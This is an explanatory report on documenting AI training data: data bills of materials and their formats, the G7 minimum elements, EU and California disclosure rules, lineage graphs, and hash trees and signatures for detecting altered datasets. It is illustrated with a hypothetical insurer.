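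Barclay and colleagues outlined a bill of materials for data in earlier theoretical work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues developed the idea into DataBOM, a prototype from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in *Blockchain-Enabled Accountability in Data Supply Chain* (2024). They chose its minimum contents based on what people need to do with a dataset. Tracing a dataset requires identifiers, versions and links to its source datasets. Checking that a use is lawful requires the licence, and reproducing the dataset requires a history of the operations on it. DataBOM also ties each operation to an identity, so people can find out who was responsible for it.

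The prototype keeps these records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly edit, while the datasets stay with their owners. In 30-minute tests, it looked up about 27 records per second. It created up to 6.5 per second at first but soon slowed to about one, because licences and histories take up a lot of space and each block has a fixed size. That would still be fast enough for an insurer that adds a few datasets a year. The tests measured speed on a local network and did not check whether people enter correct information. If someone entered a false licence, the ledger would preserve it too.

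### Dataset fields in SPDX and CycloneDX

Most organisations that write SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, and both can now describe datasets.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers extended SPDX, a standard hosted by the Linux Foundation, to cover AI. By May 2024 the group had held 82 open meetings with 92 participants, only 20 of whom attended more than six. It considered 103 possible fields for models and datasets. To be included, a field had to be relevant, have a workable representation and win general agreement. The group left more ambitious fields for later because it wanted a form short enough that people would complete it. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has 18 fields for datasets, of which six are required.

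SPDX's *Dataset* requires both a declared licence and a concluded licence for every dataset. The declared licence is the one that comes with the dataset, and the concluded licence is the one that the record's author believes applies after investigating. For Books3, the collection of pirated books, a record's author could have entered the MIT licence as declared but concluded that it did not cover the books.

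SPDX also has a field for intended use, *intendedUse*. Its description gives the example of medical data from a specific population, which developers should use only for models that make predictions about that population. The field is free text, which a person can understand but a policy engine cannot reliably compare with a permitted purpose such as "claims handling". The insurer could solve this internally by entering only terms from its own list of purposes.

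CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. *Class ComponentData*, the documentation for a programming library that supports CycloneDX 1.5, lists fields for a dataset's name, sensitive data and governance. The governance field names the data's owners, stewards and custodians, according to mix_sbom's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.DataGovernance*, which documents a library for version 1.7. At the insurer, these might be the head of claims, the analyst who maintains A and the team that runs the storage.

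*TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a competing format, objects that CycloneDX cannot show how datasets relate to one another or what role each one played. If the insurer set aside 5,000 letters from A to test its model, the bill could list A and the test set but not show that the test set came from A. *TAIBOM* also objects that SPDX has no specific schema for datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the SPDX dataset profile, released 18 months earlier.

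In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) present a tool that writes SPDX 3.0 records for AI systems. They note that practical tools of this kind are still scarce.

### The G7's ten dataset elements

The G7 cyber security agencies have tried to settle what any such record should contain, whatever its format. They published a general outline, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in June 2025 and the full list, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, in May 2026. France's agency announced the list on 13 May in ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) and credited the German and Italian agencies with negotiating it.

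The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the record itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Ten of them describe datasets. The table shows how the insurer might fill in these ten for dataset C, its public list of web links, after downloading the linked pages.

| Element | What it covers | Insurer's entry for C |
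|---|---|---|
| Name | The creator's name for the dataset | Public link list |
| Description | Main intended use in training; public or private | Pre-training; public |
| Content | Subject matter and format | Web text and images; links in a CSV file |
| Identifier | A web address or other unique reference | The list's web address |
| Hash | A value computed from the dataset file | One for the list, another for the downloaded pages |
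| Provenance | Sources, creator, collection, processing and labelling | Publisher known; authors of most pages unknown |
| Statistical properties | Measures such as averages and ranges | 2 million links, of which 1.7 million worked on 4 May |
| Sensitivity | Whether it holds personal, copyrighted, medical or other sensitive data | Personal and copyrighted data present; medical data not yet checked |
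| Dependency relationship | Software used on the dataset, and any dataset it came from | Download and filtering programs listed; any earlier list unknown |
| Licence | A link to the terms | Permissive for the list; unknown for most pages |

The gaps in this record have different causes. The medical data is marked "not yet checked", and the insurer could find much of it by scanning the pages. The insurer will probably never learn who wrote most of the pages, many of which are anonymous, or whether the people in the photographs agreed to appear there. The publisher may know whether the list came from an earlier one but refuse to say. Leaving these entries blank would hide the differences. In its 2026 rules for software, CISA tells authors to identify missing information explicitly, and Friedman and Leiserson want AI records to list "known unknowns" too.

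The G7 list includes a version and a timestamp for models and whole systems, but not for datasets. That matters for C, because the page behind a link can change from one day to the next. The list also includes the name of the algorithm used to compute a model's hash but has no matching element for datasets, so someone checking a dataset might have to guess which algorithm to use. The insurer should add a version, a timestamp and the name of the hash algorithm to its dataset records.

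Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 list does not work as a minimum, because the agencies made it voluntary and some of its elements, such as "security controls", are open-ended. They would start with a shorter list agreed by developers, customers and governments. They also think a dataset's original sources and processing history are hard to record consistently, whereas the G7 agencies include both under provenance.

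The original sources are often what a lawyer most needs to know, though a list without them would be easier to complete. Friedman and Leiserson would keep a field for them and have suppliers say so when they can't fill it in. They also distinguish the supplier, who handed over the data, from the creator and the original sources. For dataset B, the insurer knows who supplied the data but has not yet established how that seller obtained other companies' letters.

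### No separate field for purpose or consent

The G7's description element covers a dataset's current use, such as pre-training or testing. Provenance includes the collection method, such as crawling or a commercial agreement, but none of the ten elements separately records why the data was collected or what the people in it agreed to.

The insurer could therefore complete all ten elements for dataset A without answering the first question about permission. The record would show that customers wrote the letters, that some contain medical details and that the team plans to use them for fine-tuning. It would omit that customers wrote to have a claim settled, and which privacy notice applied at the time. A licence field would not help, because the customers never licensed their letters.

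This omission is understandable in a list written by cyber security agencies, but it weakens Chuvakin and Stone's expectation that a bill of materials will keep data within its intended purpose. The G7 agencies allow for extra elements, and the formats can carry them. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* lets authors add their own named properties. For A, the insurer could add the original purpose, the version of the privacy notice, any consent or objection, and a reference to the written decision that approved the new use. Another company's software might not be able to interpret these additions, so they would be more useful within the insurer than between businesses.

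### How complete public records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of this information is publicly available. They collected the details of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and used an OWASP tool to turn each model's page into an AI bill of materials. The tool scores the result in five categories:

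category score = (fields present / fields in the category) × category weight

The total score is the sum of the category scores, minus up to 25% if too many important fields are missing. Models averaged 54.3 out of 100, and none scored above 68.7.

Even that average overstates how complete the records are, because a fifth of the points are for basic fields, such as the record's format and serial number, that every record contained. Records averaged only about six of the 30 points for documentation of the model and its data. The table gives the share of records that contained each kind of information.

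| Information | Share of 97,940 records |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Names of datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |

Almost every record had text in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text. A program that checked only for empty fields would have passed nearly all the records.

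The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Seven fields, including intended use and whether training involved sensitive personal information, were empty in all 97,940 records. At least one publisher had probably written something on these subjects, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in how the tool extracts information may have affected the results. The empty fields are therefore weak evidence about what publishers disclose.

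About 65% of models with a linked research paper named a dataset, compared with 35% of the others. The share also depends on how researchers select and count models. Jewitt and colleagues started mainly from models that at least one user had "liked", and could link 39,942 of 152,246 models (about 26%) to a training dataset.

A completed field can still be wrong or useless. In the same audit, Jewitt and colleagues extracted 12,514 different dataset names from model pages but could match only 10,193 to a dataset on Hugging Face. Nearly one in five names had no match, perhaps because the author had misspelled the name or the dataset was private. Only 27.6% of models trained on datasets with a full licence and copyright notice kept the notice. The Data Provenance Initiative's findings on mislabelled licences showed that dataset pages are also unreliable.

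These studies cover public pages and records generated from them. A company's internal records could be much better, because its staff can ask the people who bought or collected the data. But a buyer who relies on a public page should expect to find a licence more often than a list of datasets, and should check both.

### Disclosure laws

Two laws now require some developers to publish information about their training data. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, following a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

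The template requires providers to name large public datasets and, for scraped content, to list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer. Providers can describe privately licensed data in more general terms and do not have to list individual works. A newspaper might discover that a developer scraped its website, but not which articles were used to train the model.

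California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that make generative AI available to Californians, including systems released since January 2022. They must post a high-level summary on their websites that includes:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
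- when the developer collected it.

Neither of these laws requires a complete data bill of materials. A buyer cannot use a general summary to verify a file or identify the exact version used to train a model. California's list, like the G7's, also omits why the data was originally collected, although developers must explain how it serves the new system's purpose.

The insurer's model would fall outside both laws, because it is not a general-purpose model and generates only a category. The AI Act separately requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Friedman and Leiserson note that this documentation covers training datasets and their provenance but does not have to be a bill of materials. A briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), suggests that the voluntary G7 list could help organisations meet some of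 their duties under the Act.

Contracts may affect the insurer sooner. Friedman and Leiserson propose that governments and other customers first require suppliers to know what is in their AI systems and to answer questions about it. Suppliers would have to hand over a bill of materials later, once there is agreement on its contents. Friedman and Leiserson worry that demanding it too early would leave suppliers rewriting the same information for each customer. They acknowledge that, while suppliers keep the records to themselves, customers have to trust a statement that the records exist and are good enough.

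### When the author is wrong or dishonest

Much of a bill of materials depends on what its author declares. The seller of dataset B could write that every customer had consented, and the record would pass a format check even if that were false. An honest author can also be wrong, for example by copying a licence from a website that displayed the wrong one.

Some fields make errors easier to trace. The G7 agencies want the record to name its author separately from the producer of the system, and to carry the author's signature. The signature identifies who vouches for the record but doesn't prove that the record is accurate. CycloneDX can also record who supplied the information in a particular field. If the insurer's analyst copied the licence for B from the seller's website, the record could name the seller as the source, and a lawyer would know whom to ask.

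Software can generate some entries as it processes the data, which reduces the chance of typing errors and deliberate omissions. It can count the letters in B and compute a hash, but it cannot determine what another company told its customers years ago. To establish that, the insurer needs documents such as the original privacy notice and the seller's contract with the company that collected the letters.

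A written declaration also has legal value. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a customer who finds something in a product that contradicts its bill of materials may have a straightforward claim for breach of contract. If the seller of B had promised in writing that it had the right to sell the letters, the insurer could seek compensation after losing its model. That risk gives the seller a reason to check its rights before selling, but it does little for the people whose letters were sold.

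### Trade secrets and attackers

Developers may also object that a detailed record reveals too much, because a carefully chosen mixture of datasets can be a competitive advantage. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret. The information is therefore often missing for the models most people use. The AI company xAI raised this objection in court in December 2025, when it sued to block AB 2013.

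Attackers could use the records too. If the insurer published its bill of materials for C with the date of its next download, an attacker would know how long they had to buy a lapsed domain and replace the content. A list of filtering programs and their versions would help the attacker write material that passes the filters. A thief could use the storage locations to find the data.

Secrecy offers limited protection, because C is already public and anyone can search it for lapsed domains. An attacker who wants to affect as many models as possible doesn't need to know which companies use it. The insurer's staff need the full record to do their work, so it makes more sense to withhold the few details that would help an attacker than to keep no record.

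Tiered access can do this by giving different readers different parts of the same record. DataBOM has controls for the purpose: permissions limit who can retrieve a dataset's record, and selective disclosure can hide particular fields or periods. The insurer could set up its records as follows:

| Reader | What the reader can see |
|---|---|
| Public | Types of data, general sources and whether personal data is present |
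| Business customers and their auditors | Dataset names, licences, hashes and known gaps |
| The insurer's data, legal and security teams | Everything, including storage locations, filters and download dates |

A supplier can sometimes answer a question without showing the record. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants to avoid AI systems built on data collected outside any data protection regime. The company could ask for a formal statement, a certificate or an assessment by an outside firm instead of the full list of sources. An assessor who inspects the records under a confidentiality agreement gives stronger evidence than the supplier's own statement, but still depends on the records being accurate.

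People whose work or personal details are in the data benefit least from these arrangements. A photographer who looked at the public version of the insurer's record would learn that C contained images from the web, but she would have to ask the insurer to search the files it downloaded to find out whether her pictures were among them.

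## How lineage is recorded from source to model

The photographer whose pictures are among the insurer's downloaded files will probably want to know which models were trained on them. A bill of materials lets the insurer tell her which models list dataset C, but it doesn't show whether a filter removed her pictures before training or whether another team has since built a new model on top of one of those models. To answer those questions, the insurer needs to record the lineage of its data and models.

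### Nodes and edges

Engineers usually store lineage as a graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each point, or node, is one version of a dataset or model. Each arrow, or edge, is a processing step that turned one node into another, such as downloading, filtering, merging or training. An edge should also carry the details that someone would need to repeat or question the step:

- the version of the code
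- the start and finish times
- the settings, such as how sure a filter had to be before it removed a letter
- the person or account that ran it.

Suppose the insurer ran its filter for injury letters on dataset A twice, once with a lax setting and once with a strict one, and each run wrote a file of letters. If the lineage graph didn't record the setting on each edge, nobody could tell from it which file was fit for training.

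Novak and colleagues treat the cards developers publish to describe their models and datasets as views of this graph at one moment. A bill of materials is another such view.

### PROV and OpenLineage

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, publishes a common vocabulary for such records, called PROV. It has entities (such as datasets and models), activities (the processing) and agents (whoever was responsible), with fixed terms to connect them. At the insurer, the training run *used* the letters, version 1 *wasGeneratedBy* the training run, and version 1 *wasAttributedTo* the data team.

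OpenLineage, an open standard hosted by a Linux Foundation group, suits lineage records that software sends while it processes data. In the standard, a "job" is a named process, such as "fine-tune sorting model", and a "run" is one execution of it. The software reports when a run starts, finishes or fails, and names the datasets it read and wrote. It can also attach "facets", which are blocks of extra detail such as a list of columns or a count of empty cells.

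Darapaneni and colleagues tried this on a small table of heart data. Their program sent OpenLineage reports from four processing stages, and a script drew the graph from those reports alone. The graph showed that the clean table had passed through a step that fills in missing values. A later user could therefore find out that six of the values had never been observed, even though they look like all the others in the table.

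*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that the vast majority of machine learning frameworks write provenance in proprietary formats, which makes it hard to share records or combine tools. Libraries such as *yProv4ML* (2025) save training run records in PROV's format instead.

Abramyan, Ala'anzy and Saeed (2026) point out in *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* that PROV describes files and activities but not how a stage computed its result. For training, this means the edge from the letters to version 1 shows that the training program read the letters, but not how much any one letter changed the model.

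### Two queries on the insurer's graph

Suppose the insurer's staff have checked the pages behind C and cleared some of them for training. The table lists the steps in the insurer's graph but omits the code versions, settings and operators.

| Date | Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Download | Dataset C | February pages |
| 10 February | Keep cleared pages | February pages | Cleared pages |
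| 20 February | Pre-train | Cleared pages | Base model |
| 2 March | Remove injury and crime letters, and names | Dataset A | 340,000 letters |
| 9 March | Fine-tune | Base model; 340,000 letters | Sorting model, version 1 |
| 4 May | Download again | Dataset C | May pages |
| 11 May | Fine-tune | Base model; fraud case notes | Fraud test model |
| 20 June | Delete objectors' letters | 340,000 letters | 338,000 letters |
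| 6 July | Fine-tune | Base model; 338,000 letters | Sorting model, version 2 |

A program finds the sources that fed version 1 by following the arrows backwards from that version until it reaches nodes with nothing before them. One path leads through the 340,000 letters to source A, and the other leads through the base model, the cleared pages and the February pages to source C. No path leads to B, which supports the data team's statement that it set B aside.

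To find which models used dataset C, the program follows the arrows forward from C. It reaches the base model, both versions of the sorting model and the fraud test model. The fraud team never opened C and may not know it exists, so a search for people who had read C would have missed their model. The program also finds that all four models descend from the February pages. If a problem exists only in the May pages, no model is affected yet.

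Both answers are only as accurate as the graph. If an edge is missing, the answer omits a source, and a false edge adds a source that the model never used.

### Observing reads and writes

The most direct way to build the graph is to log what programs do. At Google, storage and processing systems use what Novak and colleagues call event sensors to send a record of each read, write or deletion to a central log. Each record contains a job identifier, a storage identifier, the action, and some privacy and security details. Engineers don't have to remember to record anything. However, the identifiers may be bare numbers, so Google needs a separate mapping to find out what a job does, such as removing names.

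This method tends to draw too many edges. Novak and colleagues warn of "overconnected" graphs where one system serves many purposes. For example, the insurer might have a nightly program that reads 40 tables and writes 30 reports, each based on a single table. The log would show 40 reads and 30 writes but not which table went into which report. If the software draws every possible edge, it draws 1,200, of which 30 are real. If B is one of the 40 tables, every report appears to contain research-only data.

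The log can also record only the read or only the write in a processing step. Meta found some records like this in its data warehouse, because SQL queries had done only part of the processing. It matched the reads to the writes using other information from the same run, such as a job number. In a later account, Meta describes a shared software library that logs a read and the resulting write under the same key, so the two can be matched.

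The company had first asked each system's owners to send lineage signals to a central service, which went slowly. Progress sped up once the library did the logging for them. An organisation that asks 30 teams to write their own logging code can expect similar delays.

### Reading code and queries

Static analysis traces where data can go by reading a program's code without running it. It can cover a job that runs once a year, which a log would show only after the job runs. It also finds flows in code that never runs, which Meta identifies as a source of false edges. Model training is simpler for Meta to analyze because the settings file for a training job already names the input data and the model.

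A program can read a SQL query correctly and still be unable to identify the columns it uses. For example, "SELECT *" requests every column of a table without naming any, so the program needs to know what the table contains, and that may be defined in another query. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) shows an existing tool, SQLLineage, failing on an online shop's queries for this reason. SQLLineage missed four real columns in one place and added four wrong ones in another. The paper's own tool postpones an ambiguous query until it has processed the queries that define the missing table.

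They chose the example to show off their tool, so we can't tell from it how often such errors occur. At the insurer, if account numbers were among the missed columns, someone tracing the numbers would conclude that they never left dataset A.

Language models can read code too, and here a measurement exists. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale*, took 50 scripts in daily use at Microsoft, written in SQL, Python and C#. Experts worked out by hand where 1,700 output columns came from. The researchers then gave the scripts to language models and scored each answer from 0 to 1:

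score = F × S × (0.4T + 0.4R + 0.2G)

F is 1 if the answer has the required format, and S is 1 if it names exactly the right source columns. Otherwise each is 0, and if either is 0, the whole score is 0. T, R and G measure how closely the answer matches the experts on the source tables, the changes made to the data and any grouping, such as a sum per customer.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.418 with plain instructions and 0.767 when the instructions included an expert's worked example. An open model with 32 billion parameters, which a company could run on its own machines, reached 0.734 with the same help. Scores mostly fell as the scripts became more complex. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The strict scoring is still worth copying, because an answer that finds A and C but omits B would look mostly right yet be useless to a lawyer checking B's licence.

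### Matching the values

Meta also compares the data itself. Its Privacy Probes run inside live systems and sample what enters and leaves during a request. Meta gives the example of Facebook Dating, where people can state their religion but the company may not use that information to personalise its other products. If "Buddhist" enters and comes out, either alone or inside a longer record, the software treats the match as strong evidence of a flow. If "Catholic" and "Christian" enter and "count: 2" comes out, the software finds no match, even though the output depends on the input.

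Meta therefore keeps two sets of results. One contains only the matches. The other pairs every input with every output in the same request, including many with no real connection, and people review it for flows like the count.

Value matching fails when the insurer replaces names with codes to protect privacy, so the data the insurer has treated most carefully is the hardest to follow. Sampling can also miss flows. If the software checked one request in 1,000 and a flow occurred 100 times, it would have about a 90% chance of missing all 100 (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

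### Asking the engineers

None of these methods shows why someone processed the data. Google records the reason through semantic sensors, which are calls that engineers add to a program so that it declares what it is doing, such as anonymising a particular dataset. Novak and colleagues combine these declarations with the event log. Declarations can also remove false edges from an overconnected graph. The insurer's engineer could declare that the nightly program uses B for only one research report, which would remove 29 false edges.

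An engineer who wanted to hide a use of B could make the same statement, so the insurer should compare declarations with what the systems recorded. Honest declarations are also unreliable. Abramyan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that recording software data by hand distorts it, regardless of intent. Meta says that lineage traditionally came from hand-drawn diagrams and spreadsheets, which do not scale to its billions of lines of changing code.

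### What is known about coverage

Both companies combine several methods, which makes sense because the methods fail in different cases. It is hard to say how complete the resulting graphs are, because neither Meta nor Novak and colleagues give a figure for coverage, though Meta writes that it measures coverage and that doing so has helped.

*Unified Lineage System* (2025), a conference paper, describes Meta's lineage graph, which has billions of nodes and edges and more than 100 uses. Users can choose between higher precision (fewer false edges) and higher recall (fewer missing ones). According to Abramyan and colleagues, the system trades completeness for scale. That may be reasonable for a company of Meta's size, but a regulator who asks for every model that used certain data will want to know how many the graph might have missed.

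A very full lineage graph is hard to work with. Meta's engineers found the raw signals overwhelmingly complex, so the company built a tool that follows data from a source until it reaches doubtful connections, asks an engineer which to keep, and continues from those. Meta reports that this cut the work "by orders of magnitude". Rejecting a table also removes everything beyond it, which saves a great deal of time but hides a whole branch of the graph if the engineer is wrong. Meta uses Policy Zones, its system for blocking forbidden data flows, as a second safeguard.

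### Where lineage breaks

The most ordinary problem is that different copies of a dataset share a name. Novak and colleagues describe a researcher who keeps several versions of an economics dataset, filtered by year, century, country or region, and calls them all "the economics dataset". At the insurer, "trained on A" could mean trained on 400,000 letters, 340,000 or 338,000. Software can attach metadata to each copy to distinguish it from the others.

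Lineage is harder to record when a copy leaves the insurer's systems. If an analyst downloads B to her laptop, the log records the read but nothing she does with the file afterwards. If she later uploads it as "letters_final", it enters the graph as a new source with no ancestors, and a search for models that used B will miss any trained on the uploaded file. Links can even be lost within one program, when data passes from one software library to another. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) proposes that software infer these missing links by learning from repeated calls how a library's operations behave.

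Merging and deduplication cause subtler losses. Suppose two websites in C carry the same article. The cleaning program keeps one copy, and the graph may record only the site that copy came from. If the other site's owner then asks whether the insurer used her article, the search finds nothing, although the model learned from the same words. To prevent this, the program has to list every source of each item it keeps. That takes more storage, and people tend to skip it.

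The contents of a web source can change while its name stays the same. The February and May pages came from the same links but differ, so the edges into the base model have to start from the stored February copy. If the insurer deleted that copy to save space, downloading from the links again would not bring it back. Abramyan and colleagues faced the same limit when they tried to reconstruct a published calibration of a measuring instrument. They could not recover seven of its 13 inputs because the published record did not include them.

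If the insurer had downloaded a base model instead of training one, that model would be a node in the graph with no arrows leading into it, and the search for the sources of version 1 would stop there.

Synthetic data breaks lineage in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose an engineer asks a language model to write 10,000 practice letters, using 50 letters from A as examples. The new letters may not share a sentence with A, so value matching would miss the link. If the engineer saves them as "practice letters", they look like an original source. The lineage edge should record the model and its version, the instructions and the 50 examples, particularly since a model can pass on traits through text that shows no sign of them.

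### The ancestry of public datasets

For public datasets, researchers have tried to rebuild the missing graph afterwards. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, began with 83 popular datasets that developers use to train language models after pre-training. Their program used language models to work backwards from each one:

1. It collected the dataset's web page and any papers, code repositories and blog posts that the page led to.
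2. It picked out the sources the dataset was built from, leaving out works that the documents mentioned only for comparison.
3. It recorded how the dataset used each source, with a confidence level and the supporting evidence.
4. It matched informal names to actual datasets and dropped any source that was newer than the dataset supposedly built from it.
5. It repeated the process for each source.

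Tracing the lineage of the 83 datasets produced a graph of 430 datasets with 971 edges. General text datasets had many direct sources but short lines of descent. FineWeb, for example, had 111 direct sources. Mathematics datasets had longer lines of descent because their developers keep rewriting and extending the same few collections. The longest line in the graph had nine steps.

Developers had often included the same material twice without noticing. Seventeen of the 83 datasets had redundancy above 1%. Open-instruct-v1 contains both an older collection, self_instruct, and another dataset made from self_instruct, and 46.48% of open-instruct-v1's content was redundant.

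More seriously, Li and colleagues found that 19 datasets contained questions from benchmarks, the sets of questions researchers use to test models. If a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, its score is a poor measure of its ability. Caco-1.3M did not list the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH among its sources, but it contained 1,672 of the benchmark's 4,406 questions. These came through two other datasets, one of which contained 3,502 Omni-MATH questions. Anything else in an upstream dataset, such as a pirated book or a poisoned example, could spread the same way.

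An edge in the graph doesn't show which data passed from one dataset to the next, or whether it was changed. At least 1,830 of the 3,502 questions were removed or rewritten on the way to Caco-1.3M. The researchers could use the graph to decide where to look, but they still had to compare the questions to find out what had come through. Li and colleagues argue that this takes much less work than comparing every dataset with every other, which is surely true for a large collection.

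The graph can contain only what dataset creators disclosed. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which uses a closely related method, also describes dataset documentation as informal and inconsistent. When a page said only that a dataset was "based on" another, Li and colleagues' program inferred the relation from context or recorded it as direct inclusion. People reviewed the program's low-confidence answers, so a high-confidence mistake could have gone uncorrected. Kim and colleagues' program for tracing licences, which did a similar job, also made mistakes in finding sources. A graph reconstructed this way is useful for finding problems, but it is weak evidence that there are none.

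### The family trees of public models

A model's lineage can also include other models. On Hugging Face, a developer who adapts someone else's model can add a tag naming the parent model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these tags to draw family trees from the details of 1.86 million models. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations, many of them made by people with no connection to IBM.

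Further down the trees, model cards become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Only 67.04% of all models have a card. Licences also shift from restrictive terms towards permissive or share-alike ones, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. A company that picks a model several generations down therefore tends to get less information and a licence that looks more permissive. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on the site go to models that have been adapted at least twice.

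Some developers merge several models into one, and researchers often simplify the lineage of these merged models. Laufer and colleagues left them out when comparing relatives, because a family tree allows each model only one parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes keeping only the parent with the most downloads. These simplifications do little harm in a study of general patterns, but an insurer checking its own model could not leave out a parent, since that parent might have a non-commercial licence or a backdoor.

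The parent tags are voluntary, and a developer who has broken a licence has a reason to leave them out. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) presents a way to test whether one model descends from another by examining the models themselves. Its experiments included relatives of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For language models, the researchers used models with a common parent as a stand-in for grandparents and grandchildren. Such a test could help expose an undeclared parent, but the tester needs a suspected parent to compare with, and a positive result would not show what data the parent was trained on.

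### The graph after release

A model keeps receiving new inputs while it is in use. Suppose the insurer adds an assistant that answers claims handlers' questions about policies. The assistant searches a retrieval store, a collection of documents cut into passages, and sends the question and the best-matching passages to a language model. The documents affect the answer even though the model was never trained on them.

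Darapaneni and colleagues recommend keeping a lineage record for each answer that includes the question, the retrieved passages and their source documents, the instruction template, and the model's configuration. The record should also name the software that turns passages into lists of numbers for searching, because earlier similarity scores become meaningless if the insurer changes that software. Meta records similar details when its products call a language model, including which saved version of the model answered.

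Such logs are themselves sensitive. In January 2026 a US judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, as Darapaneni and colleagues recount. Before the insurer starts collecting records, it should decide how long it needs to keep each one.

When version 2 of the sorting model sends a letter to the wrong desk, a claims handler corrects it, and the insurer saves the correction to train version 3. Version 2 is then an ancestor of version 3, even if the team starts again from the base model, because version 2's mistakes determined which letters people corrected. The lineage graph can show this only if each version has its own node. If all versions shared one node, the model would appear to be its own ancestor, and nobody could tell from the graph which version's mistakes had been corrected.

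## Detecting altered data with hashes, signatures and signed training records

The insurer's lineage graph lists 340,000 letters as an input to version 1 of its sorting model, but a file can keep its name and its place in the graph while its contents change. If an employee rewrote 50 of the letters in April, the graph would look the same, and version 2 would learn from the altered text in July.

To detect the change, the insurer computes a hash of the file in March and stores it separately from the file, then computes the hash again before the July training run and compares the two. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the hashes match, the file is almost certainly identical to the March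 version. If they differ, the file has changed, but the insurer can't tell from the hashes what changed or whether it matters.

The comparison also has to cover the data the training program actually reads. If the insurer checks the letters at nine and starts training at ten, someone could swap the file in between. It is safer for the training program to hash the copy it has just loaded and stop if the hash doesn't match.

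### Checking one record with a hash tree

A single hash for the whole file doesn't show which letter changed. The insurer could hash each letter separately, which would produce a list of about 11 megabytes. But to prove to an outsider that a particular letter was in the file, it would have to hand over the whole list.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes that proof much shorter. Suppose the insurer's filter left exactly 1,048,576 cleared pages and images from dataset C, which is 2²⁰. The insurer builds the tree like this:

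1. It hashes each item, which gives 1,048,576 hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288.
3. It repeats the second step until one hash, the root, remains. This takes 20 rounds in all.

Each new hash is H(left ‖ right), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Every item therefore affects the root.

The photographer can now check for herself whether her picture is in the collection. The insurer gives her a proof made up of the picture's position and 20 sibling hashes, one from each level below the root. She hashes her picture, joins the result to the first sibling hash and hashes again, then repeats this with each remaining sibling. She compares the final hash with the root that the insurer published earlier. The sibling hashes take up 640 bytes, and the proof contains none of the other pictures. If the collection doubled,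 she would need one more hash.

The tree also helps the insurer find a change. Its staff compare the stored tree with a newly computed one, starting at the root and following whichever branch differs, and reach an altered item after 20 levels. This requires keeping the full tree, about 67 megabytes of hashes. Producing a proof is fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports an average of 0.007 milliseconds, though for records of a language model's calculations in a graphics processor's memory, not a dataset on disk.

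The photographer's proof works only for an exact copy. If the insurer shrank her picture before storing it, the stored copy has a different hash from her original. An insurer that wanted to hide the picture could also say it had no proof to give her. To prove that the picture is absent, the insurer would have to sort the hashes before building the tree and show her the two adjacent hashes that hers would fall between.

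Outsiders can guess the contents of a short record from its hash. If a record says only "burst pipe" or "stolen car", anyone can hash both phrases and see which result matches. The insurer can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each record before hashing it.

### Signatures and append-only logs

An intruder who can rewrite the letters may also be able to replace the stored root. The insurer can make this harder by digitally signing the root with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but the intruder would need the private key to sign a replacement root. The insurer should therefore keep that key away from the people and programs that can edit the data.

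The NSA and its partners advise that each person who revises a signed dataset should sign the new version, using methods expected to resist quantum computers. When the insurer deletes the objectors' 2,000 letters in June, the employee who runs the deletion would sign the new root. An auditor could then distinguish this change from the unsigned edits made in April. The signature identifies only the key used to approve the change, and a thief could have used that key.

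Signatures don't stop the insurer itself from discarding the March version and signing a replacement with a false date. An append-only log makes this detectable because each new entry includes the hash of the previous one. If someone rewrites the March entry, every later entry stops matching. An insider who controls the whole log could still rebuild it from March onwards, so an outsider, such as the insurer's auditor, should keep a copy of a recent entry.

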